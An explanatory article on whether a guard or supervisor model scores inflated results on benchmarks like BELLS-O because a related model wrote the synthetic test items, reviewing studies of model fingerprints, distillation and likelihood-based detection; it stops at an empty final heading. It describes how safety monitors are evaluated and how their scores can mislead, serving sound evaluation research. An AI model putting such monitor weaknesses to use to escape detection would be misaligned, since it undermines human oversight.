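# Author fingerprints in synthetic text, and why a supervisor model can score well on data written by a related model

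## What is a supervisor model, and why is it tested on machine-written text?

A supervisor model, also called a guard model, filter or monitor, reads the inputs or outputs of an AI system and labels them harmful or benign. If someone asks a chatbot how to break into a neighbour's email account, an input supervisor should flag the request before the chatbot answers, and an output supervisor should flag the answer if the chatbot gives one. A company that relies on a supervisor wants to know how often it is right, so researchers test it on harmful and benign texts whose correct labels they already know. Language models now write many of these texts and leave statistical traces in them, so a supervisor might do well on a test partly because it is related to the model that wrote the texts.

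### Guard models and general models

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark that compares 33 supervisors from 17 developers, sorts them into two classes. Specialised supervisors are small or medium-sized models that developers train only for safety detection. Meta's Llama Guard is the standard early example, and Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian came later. Generalist supervisors are ordinary language models, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, that a deployer uses zero-shot, meaning with an instruction but no training on examples of the task. The instruction can be little more than a question about whether the message is harmful. An earlier edition of the benchmark found that generalists given such a simple question outperformed commercial supervisors.

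In practice, specialised systems and general-purpose models differ mostly in speed. Almost every specialised system in BELLS-O took half a second or less per prompt. The only general-purpose model that took less than half a second was Ministral 3B, a three-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral AI.

Developers rarely train a specialised supervisor from scratch. They usually fine-tune a general model, which means they continue its training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. This changes the model's behaviour but keeps most of what it has already learned. Waibl and colleagues therefore count two specialised supervisors, WildGuard and PolyGuard-Ministral, as members of the Mistral family, alongside the models that Mistral itself sells.

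### Two error rates

The detection rate is the share of harmful items that a supervisor labels harmful. (Many papers call it recall.) The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it labels harmful. Here are three imaginary supervisors, with invented counts, on a test of 100 harmful and 300 benign items:

| Supervisor | Harmful items flagged | Benign items flagged | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
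|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 100 | 3 of 300 | 90% | 1% |
| B | 90 of 100 | 60 of 300 | 90% | 20% |
| C | 100 of 100 | 300 of 300 | 100% | 100% |

Supervisor C has a perfect detection rate but is useless because it flags everything. A and B have the same detection rate, but their false alarm rates make one clearly better than the other. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a dataset for testing guard models, reports both rates for this reason, and *Omni-UBench* (2026) warns that a high safety score can come from indiscriminate flagging.

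In live use, the gap between A and B is larger than the table suggests because most real messages are harmless. In *Backprompting*, Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025) built a health-advice detector at IBM and designed its training around the expectation that the vast majority of texts would break no rule. Suppose 50 messages in 10,000 are harmful, and A and B each catch 45. If A also flags about 100 harmless messages and B flags 1,990, roughly one in three of A's flags is correct, compared with one in 45 of B's.

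On the BELLS-O test of user requests, the commercial filter Lakera Guard and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 detected nearly the same share of harmful items (89.6% and 89.5%), but Lakera Guard's false-positive rate was 20.3% and GPT-5.2's was 0.3%.

Some supervisors trade a high rate of one error for a low rate of the other. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderators, the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma wrongly flagged only 3.8% of benign items but missed 50.2% of harmful ones. General-purpose models missed 18.2% of harmful items on average and wrongly flagged 32.9% of benign ones. This trade-off is not inevitable, since WildGuard did better than that average on both counts, with 10.9% missed and 13.1% wrongly flagged.

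False-positive rates also depend heavily on which benign items a test contains. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases and expect that including them would have raised the rate for both classes of supervisor. A low false-positive rate on their test therefore means only that a supervisor seldom flags plainly innocent requests.

### Why test makers generate their items

Few researchers can get messages from real users, which would be the obvious source of test items. Cheng and colleagues point out that only a handful of companies hold large logs of prompts and responses, that these logs are proprietary, and that privacy makes the shortage worse in fields such as health care and finance. Even researchers with access would have to search through many messages to find enough harmful ones, because most are harmless.

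Publishing harmful text is also a problem, especially for tests of output filters. These tests need answers that really are harmful, and Waibl and colleagues found few in existing datasets, with good reason, because dangerous instructions should not circulate. Writing items by hand has limits too. The BELLS-O team refused on ethical grounds to hand-write requests in the category of harm to minors.

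Existing collections are also unbalanced. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether language models refuse unsafe requests, mapped ten earlier datasets onto 44 categories of harm. Fraud, system intrusion, sexual content and social stereotypes were heavily over-represented, while self-harm, crimes involving animals and violations of personal privacy were scarce. Removing duplicates and weak items left too few instructions in many categories for a balanced test, so new ones had to be created to reach ten in each.

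A generator, which here means the model that wrote a test's synthetic (machine-written) items, can fill such gaps on demand. For each of eleven harm categories, BELLS-O planned to use 30 hand-written requests, 40 from existing datasets and 30 synthetic ones. Two categories had too little outside material, so BELLS-O used more synthetic requests there, which brought the total to 380 of the 1,100 harmful requests. A language model wrote every response in the output test.

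Machine-written text is also more realistic than human-written text for testing output filters, because these filters check text from a model when deployed. Cheng and colleagues make this point about training data, which people have mostly curated by hand, but it applies to testing too. It applies less easily to input filters, which mostly check text written by people. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) adds that generated data can be adapted when the list of harms changes.

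Synthetic data is common but not the norm. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of 144 open datasets for language-model safety, found that people wrote about half of them by hand. Of the 102 released since 2023, 21 consisted entirely of machine-written prompts or questions, most often from some version of GPT-3.5. The review also found that 34 of the 59 datasets published in 2024 drew wholly or partly on older ones. Reusing data saves work, but it raises the chance that a supervisor was trained on the test items. Newly generated items avoid at least this problem.

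Some developers keep synthetic text out of their tests. *Fence* (2026), a method for building small guard models, uses generated examples for training and validation but tests only on real queries that people have labelled. The developers wanted to avoid rewarding a model for fitting the quirks of synthetic data. They could do this because they had production logs, but one of their two test sets still contained only 46 unsafe queries, so missing a single one lowers the detection rate by more than two percentage points.

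### Why the generator is often a relative

Most commercial models refuse to write harmful requests, and many refuse even to handle them. Waibl and colleagues chose Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to rank candidate items for quality because stricter models tend to refuse that job. To write the requests, test makers often use an "uncensored" model, which is usually an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) that somebody has modified so that it no longer refuses.

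BELLS-O used an uncensored model called Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition. *X-Guard* (2025), which presents a multilingual supervisor, used an uncensored Llama model to write harmful responses for the training data, and several other Llama models were among the judges that labelled the data. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) describes 500 safety-related prompts from an uncensored version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

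Uncensored models tend to come from a few model families. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models on the sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Llama, Gemma and Mistral account for 84% of the Western-origin entries with an identifiable base, and Qwen for 80% of the Chinese-origin ones. Many specialised supervisors are built on the same four families: Llama Guard comes from Llama, ShieldGemma from Gemma, WildGuard from Mistral and Qwen3Guard from Qwen. So when a test maker generates data with an uncensored model and then tests a broad range of supervisors, at least one supervisor is almost certain to be related to the generator.

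"Related" needs a definition, and Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, supply a usable one from their work on models that grade other models. They call two models related in any of these cases:

- They are the same model.
- One descends from the other, either because a developer fine-tuned it from the other or because a developer trained it on the other's outputs. Training a model to reproduce another model's outputs is called distillation.
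- They belong to one developer's family, such as different sizes or versions of GPT. Members of a family usually share a basic design, and their developer has trained them on much of the same data.

Outsiders cannot always tell which case applies, or whether any does. Li and colleagues note that developers often do not disclose their training data, so a model may have learned from another company's model without any public record of it. Supervisors listed as "unrelated" therefore have no known relation, but they may have an undisclosed one.

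The origins of the BELLS-O generator and Ministral 3B are fairly well documented. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, the generator is a variant of Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501 that the developer dphn.ai fine-tuned with the company Venice.ai. Ministral 3B comes from a later release in the same line. *Ministral 3* (2026), the technical report on that release, describes how Mistral cut parts out of the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1 to leave a 14-billion-parameter model, then trained that model to match the original's predictions. Mistral repeated the process to make models of 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, training each to match Mistral Small 3.1. The generator and the small supervisor are therefore related through Mistral's 24-billion-parameter models, although neither descends from the other.

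### Fingerprints, perplexity and embeddings

An author fingerprint is an unintended statistical regularity in a model's text that helps identify the model. It might be frequent use of certain words, a typical sentence length, a punctuation habit, or a combination of many tendencies too slight for a reader to notice. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) call these regularities "natural fingerprints". In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) found them even in distilled models.

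A watermark also identifies the source of a text, but developers add it deliberately, typically by slightly biasing the model's word choices according to a secret pattern. Anyone who holds the key can later check for that pattern. A fingerprint is unintentional, so it has no key and no setting that turns it off, and researchers have to find it by comparing samples of text.

Two measurements help in describing how one model responds to another's writing. The first is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a particular model. A language model reads a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible next token a probability. For a text of N tokens,

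perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) ),

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the text. If the model gave every token that actually occurred a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, as though the model had been choosing among four equally likely options at each step. Low perplexity means that the model would have predicted the text well. The same text can have a low perplexity for one model and a high one for another, and neither value is a verdict on whether the text is harmful.

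An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model uses to represent a text internally. Texts that the model treats as similar usually have embeddings that lie close together. The pattern of distances and directions among these vectors is the model's representational geometry. Two models with similar geometries sort texts in similar ways, whatever the texts are about.

In the first run of BELLS-O, the small Ministral 3B finished well ahead of every other supervisor, including much larger models and guards trained only for this task. A derivative of another Mistral model had written the synthetic items. Waibl and colleagues found this suspicious and proposed that Ministral 3B had detected the related model's fingerprint in the text.

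## Can a text be traced to the model that wrote it, and do related models share the traces?

Waibl and colleagues' explanation of Ministral 3B's score works only if the synthetic items carry traces of the model that wrote them and other Mistral models leave similar traces. Researchers have tested both conditions with trained classifiers. Texts clearly carry such traces. How far related models share them is less clear and depends a lot on how the models are related.

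### How to measure a fingerprint

In the standard experiment, researchers give the same prompts to several models and collect the replies. They train a classifier on most of the replies, each labelled with the model that wrote it, and then measure how often it names the right model for the rest. Because every model answers the same prompts, the classifier cannot rely on differences in topic. If all the models wrote alike, it could do no better than chance, which is 20% for five models and 50% for two. Accuracy above chance is therefore evidence of a fingerprint. It is only a lower bound on how much signal the text contains, since a better classifier might find more.

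Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, ran this experiment on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 texts from each model, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. They fine-tuned an existing embedding model to identify which of the five models wrote a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time. With only two candidates, accuracy was between 97.2% and 99.9%, depending on the pair.

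Smaller open-weight models were almost as easy to tell apart. The classifier reached 96.3% on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, where chance is 25%. For the base versions of the same four models it reached 87.3%. (A base model has learned to continue text from a large corpus but has had no further training as an assistant.)

A classifier might do well by learning patterns specific to one set of prompts. To test for this, Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on replies to one of four prompt collections and tested them on replies to the other three. The collections came from different sources, and two consisted of real conversations with users. Accuracy ranged from 88.3% to 99.1%, so most of what the classifiers had learned also worked on the other collections.

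They also tested the classifier on texts that should differ little. A language model picks each token partly at random, and users can adjust how it does so. When the classifier had to identify which of two such settings produced a text by Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy never exceeded 59.6%, where chance is 50%. The fingerprint seems to depend much more on the model than on these settings.

A classifier needs little text to identify which model wrote a reply. Given only the first token, it was right about half the time for both the five chat models and the four smaller assistants. Accuracy rose with length and levelled off after about 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. Asking the smaller models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 93.0%.

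The first-token result probably does not carry over to synthetic test requests. It reflects how different assistants begin their answers (GPT-4o often starts with "Certainly", for example), and those openings don't suit a message written in a user's voice.

How easily a text can be traced to a model also depends on the kind of text. Modarres and colleagues trained a classifier on replies from eight models and tested it on new prompts covering five kinds of task. Chance was 12.5%. The classifier correctly identified the model behind 95.3% of the argument and advice pieces, 87.8% of the creative pieces and 84.7% of the explanations. Its accuracy was only 35.9% for rewrites of a given text and 39.4% for pieces combining given sources. Modarres and colleagues think this is because such prompts fix much of the content and structure.

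By the same reasoning, a generator that invents a harmful request should leave a stronger fingerprint than one that rewords an existing request, though this is a guess. Neither Sun's team nor Modarres's tested harmful requests written in a user's voice, so their accuracy figures may be too high for the synthetic requests in a benchmark like BELLS-O. The figures are a better guide to BELLS-O's output test, where the items are answers.

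### Which features give a model away

To find out where the signal lies, Sun and colleagues removed or scrambled parts of the texts and trained the classifier again on what remained:

| What the classifier could see | Five chat models (chance 20%) | Four base models (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| The full text | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% | 68.3% |
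| The same letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| Markdown formatting only | 73.1% | 38.5% |

Putting the words in random order destroys grammar and argument, but it lowered the classifier's accuracy on the chat models by only about eight points. Most of the signal must therefore come from which words a model uses and how often. Scrambling the letters, which also destroys the words, lowered accuracy to about twice the chance level.

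Some of these habits are easy to spot once pointed out. GPT-4o often used "such as" and "overall", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often used "according to" and "based on". Other habits are too subtle to notice in a single reply, such as Claude using "the", "and", "to" and "of" less often than the other four models did. A simple linear classifier given only weighted counts of words and word pairs still identified the model with 85.5% accuracy.

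For the markdown test, the researchers kept the marks that produce headings, bold text, lists and code, and replaced everything else with a placeholder. This was enough to identify which model wrote most of the chat models' replies. It worked far less well on base models, which mostly write plain text, and would presumably help little with requests in a user's voice for the same reason. Accuracy on the chat models stayed above 90% after another model had paraphrased their replies, so the signal includes more than wording and formatting.

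McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024), in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, got good results with even simpler tools. They counted n-grams, which are runs of n neighbouring items, in this case two to four words, three to five characters, or two to four parts of speech (an adjective followed by a noun, for example). They fed the counts to a gradient-boosting classifier, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Its average F1 score was 0.91 on a collection of texts by people, ChatGPT and Claude. F1 combines the share of an author's texts that the classifier finds with the share of its attributions to that author that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

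They then used the same features for an easier task, telling human text from machine text, and tested the classifier on topics and models that were not in its training data. New topics made no significant difference, but the classifier missed many more machine texts when they came from a new model. This suggests that a good part of what it had learned was specific to particular models rather than a general "AI style".

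### Do newer models still leave fingerprints?

The models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier. Models have since become better at writing like people, but their punctuation and layout still identify them. *SurfacePrint* (Zhang, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) describes each text with 97 typographic measurements, such as the share of curly apostrophes, the use of long dashes and the spacing around headings. It tests 17 models released between December 2022 and May 2026.

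Their classifier labelled texts as human-written or machine-written, without identifying the model. They report AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random machine text higher than a random human one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. The average over the 17 models was 0.983, and for every model since GPT-4o mini in July 2024 it was between 0.987 and 0.998. Established detectors that rely on how predictable the prose is did worse on newer models. One scored 0.998 on Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.847 on the much newer Gemma 4 E4B.

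Much of this signal is easy to remove. Removing all spaces and line breaks lowered the average to 0.889. Zhang and colleagues concede that anyone could defeat the method by standardising a text's punctuation and layout.

Classifiers can still tell recent models apart. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied Sun and colleagues' method to texts of 90 to 220 words from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. Trained on about 30,000 texts per family, the classifier identified the right family 99.6% of the time. Its accuracy was 95.0% on patents and Stack Exchange answers, two kinds of text absent from its training data.

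Modarres and colleagues got a lower figure, 81.4%, for a set of models that included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Small 3.2. But they had eight candidates, a simple linear classifier and only 799 prompts, so I would not read the difference as a sign that fingerprints are getting weaker.

There are other signs of convergence, however. *Beyond Via* (2026) covers abstracts of academic papers polished by models from four families. A classifier told the four apart only about 60% of the time, against 25% by chance, and the differences between models may be narrowing. Low accuracy fits the rewriting results above, since polishing leaves a model little freedom, but that does not explain any narrowing as easily.

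Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate detector on each model's texts and tested it on the other models' texts. The detector for GPT-4o mini did well on later flagship models from every company (AUROC 0.848 to 0.972) but poorly on models from before 2024 (0.593 to 0.682). Recent models from different companies apparently share many typographic patterns. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026), which compared texts containing health misinformation, similarly found that whether a model dated from 2024 or 2026 predicted its style better than its family did.

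Two models may write alike because they are related, or just because they came out in the same year. A fair test of family resemblance therefore has to include unrelated models from the same year.

### Where fingerprints come from

Commercial models differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show what causes a fingerprint. Suzuki and colleagues therefore trained their own models and removed one difference at a time. They began with six existing base models of about 7 billion parameters, each from a different family: Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen2, Falcon, Pythia and Sarashina2. Each model continued web pages from their first 50 characters. A classifier trained on a million texts per model correctly identified which model wrote a text 85.0% of the time.

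Next they trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens of text. They then trained several models of one size on that text, changing only one training setting at a time. One of these settings was the random seed, a number that fixes both the model's starting weights and the order of its training data.

The chance level differs between these experiments, so the last column of the table shows how far accuracy rose from chance towards 100%:

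| What differed between the models | Chance | Accuracy | Share of the distance from chance to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family, including training data | 16.7% | 85.0% | 82% |
| Size | 33.3% | 55.6% | 33% |
| Learning rate (how large a step each update takes) | 33.3% | 49.4% | 24% |
| Random seed | 33.3% | 46.1% | 19% |
| Starting weights only | 33.3% | 39.9% | 10% |

Sharing the training data removed most of the fingerprint, which makes sense because a language model learns to imitate its data. Some of the clues in the six-family experiment came from how developers had prepared their data. For instance, one clue that a text came from Sarashina2 was strings like "XXXX", which often stand in for e-mail addresses and phone numbers on web pages.

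The researchers were surprised that two models with the same design and the same training data can differ measurably just because they saw the data in a different order. The order mattered more than the starting weights, at least for how often the models used particular words.

These small traces may matter less in commercial models. When Suzuki and colleagues trained for longer, up to a trillion tokens, models that differed only in data order or starting weights became harder to tell apart. But no company trains two products that differ only in these ways, and Suzuki and colleagues expect that developers could not completely remove fingerprints in practice.

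The starting weights leave a clearer trace inside a model than in its text. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random token sequences to untrained models. A model with 1.2 billion parameters predicted one particular token for up to 10.2% of the sequences, although one would expect the predictions to be spread evenly over the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Changing the seed changed which token the model predicted most often.

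The bias survived training. A statistical test called SeedPrint used models' internal responses to random inputs to match trained models to their own starting weights. It did not match them to other models' starting weights, even though all the models had trained on the same data in the same order. This is good evidence that each model is distinctive from the start. But SeedPrint requires access to a model's internal vectors, so this result does not show that anyone could recover the seed from a text.

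Further training that turns a base model into an assistant can change its style a great deal. Zhang and colleagues compared base and assistant versions of five models, after removing spaces and line breaks from the texts. The average AUROC for telling the models' texts from human ones was 0.771 for the base versions and 0.917 for the assistant versions, and only Llama 2 showed no increase. Sun and colleagues could tell text by the base version of Qwen2.5 7B from text by its assistant version 96.8% of the time.

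### What relatives share

Models from the same family seem to write alike, since a classifier confuses them with each other more than it confuses unrelated models. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and it reached 59.8% accuracy. The same method had reached 96.3% on four models from different families. Chance was 25% in both cases. The classifier most often confused models that were close in size. It told the 14-billion and 32-billion models apart 63.1% of the time, compared with 85.5% for the 14-billion and 72-billion models.

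Modarres and colleagues found the same pattern among four Llama models. Accuracy at telling two of the models apart ranged from 61.4% to 72.1%, where 50% is chance. Two generations of Llama were often easier to separate than two sizes of the same generation.

McGovern and colleagues plotted how often each model used each part of speech. The LLaMA models had nearly the same profile regardless of size. The profiles of models from BigScience, an open research collaboration, did not resemble each other, so models from the same developer do not always share a style.

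Confusion is only indirect evidence, because two models can be hard to tell apart even if they are unrelated. For a more direct test, Ko and colleagues took four versions from each of their five model families, trained classifiers on the oldest version only, and tested them on the other three. Scores should fall to about 20% if a classifier had learned only the traits of one version, and stay near 99% if it had learned only traits shared across the family. Sun and colleagues' method scored 72.0%, and 65.3% when the kind of text changed as well.

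Ko and colleagues' own method, ATLAS, scored 84.3% on new versions, 12 points above the best ordinary classifier. It adapts one language model separately to each family's texts. It then attributes a new text to the family whose adapted version best predicts it, token by token, while limiting how much any single token can count. This is close to comparing perplexities. ATLAS's lead on new versions suggests that family habits show up well in a model's predictions.

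A fingerprint is therefore partly shared within a family and partly individual. Enough is shared for a classifier to recognise most texts by a version it has never seen, but the individual differences still cause many mistakes. In the Ko experiment, mistakes were far more common on texts by an unseen version than on texts about a new topic.

In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured the resemblance between models without using any generated text. They gave 250 fixed prompts to 32 open-weight models, recorded the 20 tokens that each model ranked highest as the next one (read from a layer close to the output), and calculated how much the lists overlapped, with 1 meaning identical lists. The average overlap was 0.48 for models trained on identical data, 0.39 for a fine-tuned model and its base, 0.37 to 0.38 for other models from the same developer, and 0.22 for models with no documented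 relationship.

The ranges for these groups overlap, so a single score cannot prove that two particular models are related, but the averages show that related models tend to predict similar words. Shared training data seems to be a large part of the reason, and it can make models similar even when they belong to different product families. In a further comparison, which corrected for vocabulary that all models share, pairs of models from different organisations scored between 0.35 and 0.43 if both had trained on the Pile, a public text collection. Pairs with no documented relationship scored 0.15.

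### How style passes from one model to another

Developers often train models on text written by other models, and the new models pick up some of those models' habits. Sun and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning two copies of the Qwen2.5 7B base model, one on replies by Llama 3.1 8B and the other on replies by Gemma 2 9B to the same prompts. A classifier could then tell the two copies' outputs apart 98.9% of the time.

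In the reverse experiment, they fine-tuned the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues. This nearly erased the difference between the two model families, as the accuracy of telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%.

These results show that students of different teachers write differently and that students of the same teacher write alike, but not that a student writes like its own teacher. Ko and colleagues tested that with six public models whose developers had named the teacher. ATLAS had to attribute each student's texts to GPT, Claude or Gemini, and for each of the six it picked the right teacher for between 63.3% and 93.6% of the texts. Two of the students had learned from GPT, one built on a Qwen model and the other on a Llama model, and ATLAS attributed both to GPT.

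ATLAS gave similarly lopsided results for several commercial models with no known teacher. It matched 93.8% of the texts by MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo and 85.2% of those by Kimi K2.6 to Claude, and 90.6% of those by DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT. Frontier models with no special training also took almost every text by the later Kimi K3 for Claude's, according to *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), so the resemblance to Claude does not depend on ATLAS.

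None of this proves that these companies trained on Claude's or GPT's outputs. ATLAS had only three families to choose from, and a developer's model could pick up another model's habits from web pages that contain its text. Either way, a supervisor and a generator from different developers may write alike.

Sometimes a single habit can be traced from a model into the text it writes. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) studied small and medium-sized models that other researchers had fine-tuned on synthetic documents about five unrelated subjects, including cake baking, drug approval and Roman concrete. A version of Claude Sonnet wrote the documents and kept inventing the same expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez. On four of the subjects, she appeared in 24.6% to 56.0% of the documents.

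Brzozowski and colleagues then had the fine-tuned models write from almost empty prompts, using a technique that exaggerates whatever fine-tuning has changed. Dr. Rodriguez turned up in the output of every model, as a chemist in one place and a chief technology officer in another, although nobody had meant to teach the models about her. She appeared in 30.5% of the outputs on those four subjects, but would presumably appear less often in ordinary use, without the exaggeration. It is unclear why the cake-baking models mentioned her in 49% of their outputs when she was in only 0.5% of their training documents.

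A student model can inherit its teacher's habits and still be easy to distinguish from it. Modarres and colleagues compared three teachers with smaller models distilled from them. Their classifier separated the Llama pair 74.6% of the time and the Gemma pair 77.9%. For Mistral NeMo 12B and its 8-billion-parameter student it reached 99.6%, which is higher than for many pairs of unrelated models. These results are compatible with those of Ko and colleagues, who asked which of three families a student resembled most, because a student can be closer to its teacher than to any other family and still have many habits of its own.

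The Mistral pair is a reason for caution about the BELLS-O case, because Mistral also used distillation to make Ministral 3B. Two models' shared ancestry is not enough to determine how similarly they write.

There is a similar doubt about the generator, which dphn.ai fine-tuned from a Mistral model. Sun and colleagues' experiment with the ChatGPT dialogues shows how much of a model family's style fine-tuning can replace. If dphn.ai trained the generator on text from another company's model, the BELLS-O items may carry more of that model's fingerprint than of Mistral's, and Ministral 3B would have had less of its own family's style to recognise.

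## Can a related model pick up these traces without being trained to?

Classifiers that identify authors learn from labelled examples, usually thousands of them. A zero-shot supervisor gets no such examples and is instructed only to judge whether a message is harmful. The generator's fingerprint can therefore explain Ministral 3B's lead only if Ministral 3B responded to it without being trained to, and more strongly than unrelated supervisors did. Waibl and colleagues think a supervisor can do this when its representational geometry overlaps with the generator's.

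A model trained for the task does not need such overlap. Sun and colleagues repeated their five-model experiment with several older embedding models in place of their usual one. ELMo, a 2018 model that does not use the chat models' transformer design, identified the right author 90.8% of the time. BERT, T5 and GPT-2 reached between 90.5% and 92.1%, only five to seven points below the usual model. With just ten labeled training samples, accuracy on the four smaller assistants was already 40.3%, where chance is 25%.

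Almost any language model can be trained to detect these traces. It is still unclear whether a model related to the author can detect them without training on examples labeled by author. It might do so through its predictions, since a related model should assign the text a higher probability, or through its internal vectors for the text.

### How well a relative predicts the text

Whatever else a supervisor does with a text, it also computes how expected each token is. Call the writer's next-token probabilities p and the reader's q. The reader's loss on a token is −log q(token), which is large when the token is a surprise. Averaged over the tokens that the writer tends to produce, the loss is

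Σ p(token) × (−log q(token)) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy, the average of −log p(token). It is the loss of a reader whose probabilities match the writer's exactly. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(token)/q(token)). It is the extra loss when the reader's probabilities differ from the writer's, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. The perplexity defined earlier is e raised to the power of the average loss.

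H(p) is the same for every reader, so readers' losses on one writer's text differ only in the KL term, which should be smaller for a relative. Suppose it is 0.1 nats per token for a relative and 0.4 for a stranger. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms.) Waibl and colleagues told their generator to write requests of 5 to 25 words, so a request might be 20 tokens long. The extra loss would be 2 nats for the relative and 8 for the stranger. With that 6-nat gap, the relative typically gives the request about 400 times the probability that the stranger does.

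That looks like a strong signal, but detecting it requires comparing the two readers' losses. A supervisor has only its own loss, which adds the KL term to the writer's entropy. If the related writer's entropy is 2.5 nats per token and an unrelated writer's is 2.1, with KL terms of 0.1 and 0.4, the supervisor's loss is 2.6 on the related writer's text and 2.5 on the unrelated writer's, so loss alone would make the unrelated writer seem slightly closer to the supervisor.

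Average loss is also noisier on short texts. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) proves that a reader's average loss settles near the value in the formula as a text gets longer, and that the probability of a large deviation falls exponentially with length. In the simplest case, where tokens are independent, the fluctuations over N tokens are proportional to 1/√N. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 2 nats (an invented figure), the average over 20 tokens fluctuates by about 0.45, which is more than the gap of 0.3 between relative and stranger. Over 500 tokens it fluctuates by about 0.09. A relative would therefore have a much better chance of picking up the traces in a long answer than in a one-line request.

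Both p and q also depend on context. The generator wrote its requests after a long instruction with examples and a list of ideas to avoid, while the supervisor reads each request after a short question about harm. Even if the two were copies of the same model, their next-token probabilities would differ in these contexts, so the KL term would not be zero.

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated the divergence between many pairs of open-weight models from the probabilities they gave to the same 10,000 texts. The median was 0.40 bits per byte of text for a fine-tuned model and its base, 0.95 for random pairs of the same model type (such as two Mistral models) and 2.2 for random pairs across all types. Related models' predictions were therefore closer, as the argument requires, but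 the sizes of these gaps are harder to apply to synthetic text, because the texts came from a public collection and none of the compared models had written them. Merely storing a model's weights at 8-bit precision also produced a median divergence of 0.44 from the original model, slightly more than fine-tuning did.

The pattern holds for conversational text too. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) maps models by the probabilities they give to responses, and the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families each occupy a coherent region. *Landscape of Thoughts* (2025) reports perplexities between 1.4 and 2.0 for four Llama 3 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on reasoning text written by the largest of them. The range is narrow, but the experiment included no unrelated model, so the text may have been easy for any model to predict.

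### What likelihood detectors show

Researchers have used these probabilities to detect machine-written text for years. *DetectGPT* (2023) rests on the idea that a model's own text sits near a local peak of probability for that model, so that small changes make it less likely. The detector makes k slightly altered versions of a text x and computes

d(x) = log q(x) − (1/k) × Σ log q(altered version),

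where the sum runs over the k versions. A high d suggests that a machine wrote the text. The altered versions supply what a lone supervisor lacks, namely a reference point that shows whether a loss is low for this particular text.

DetectGPT was designed for q to be the model that wrote the text. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2023) also tested other models as q. It used 23 models to score text by 15 models, mixed with an equal amount of human writing. On text by Meta's OPT-6.7B, the model itself had an AUROC of 0.91, and its OPT relatives scored 0.87 to 0.89. The best unrelated model scored 0.86, and a GPT-2 model the same size as that one scored 0.84.

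This family effect is in the predicted direction but tiny, and the detector's size mattered far more. OPT-125M, with 125 million parameters, was the best fully trained detector on average. On ChatGPT's text it scored 0.81, while OPT-6.7B scored 0.58 and GPT-J-6B scored 0.45, which is worse than guessing. Mireshghallah and colleagues explain that small models give high probability to text from models of their own size or larger, whereas large models give high probability mainly to text from other large models. A small supervisor might therefore respond to machine-written text in general, whatever its family. That would be another explanation for a small model's lead, although the small models in this study were far smaller than Ministral 3B.

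*Efficient Detection of LLM-generated Texts with a Bayesian Surrogate Model* (2023) tested all nine combinations of three writers and three scorers, and detection was best when the same model wrote and scored the text. Later work tries to correct for a mismatch between writer and scorer. *kNNProxy* (2026) uses retrieved examples to bring a substitute model's predictions closer to those of the unknown writer. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Chen and Khisti, 2025) instead measures how predictability changes from token to token and compares the pattern with stored human and machine references.

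In all these methods, a program outside the model collects the probabilities, compares them with a baseline and applies a threshold. A zero-shot supervisor does not receive its perplexity on the text as an input. It still computes the probabilities as it reads, and they could influence its answer, but the detectors' success does not show that they do.

### Representational geometry

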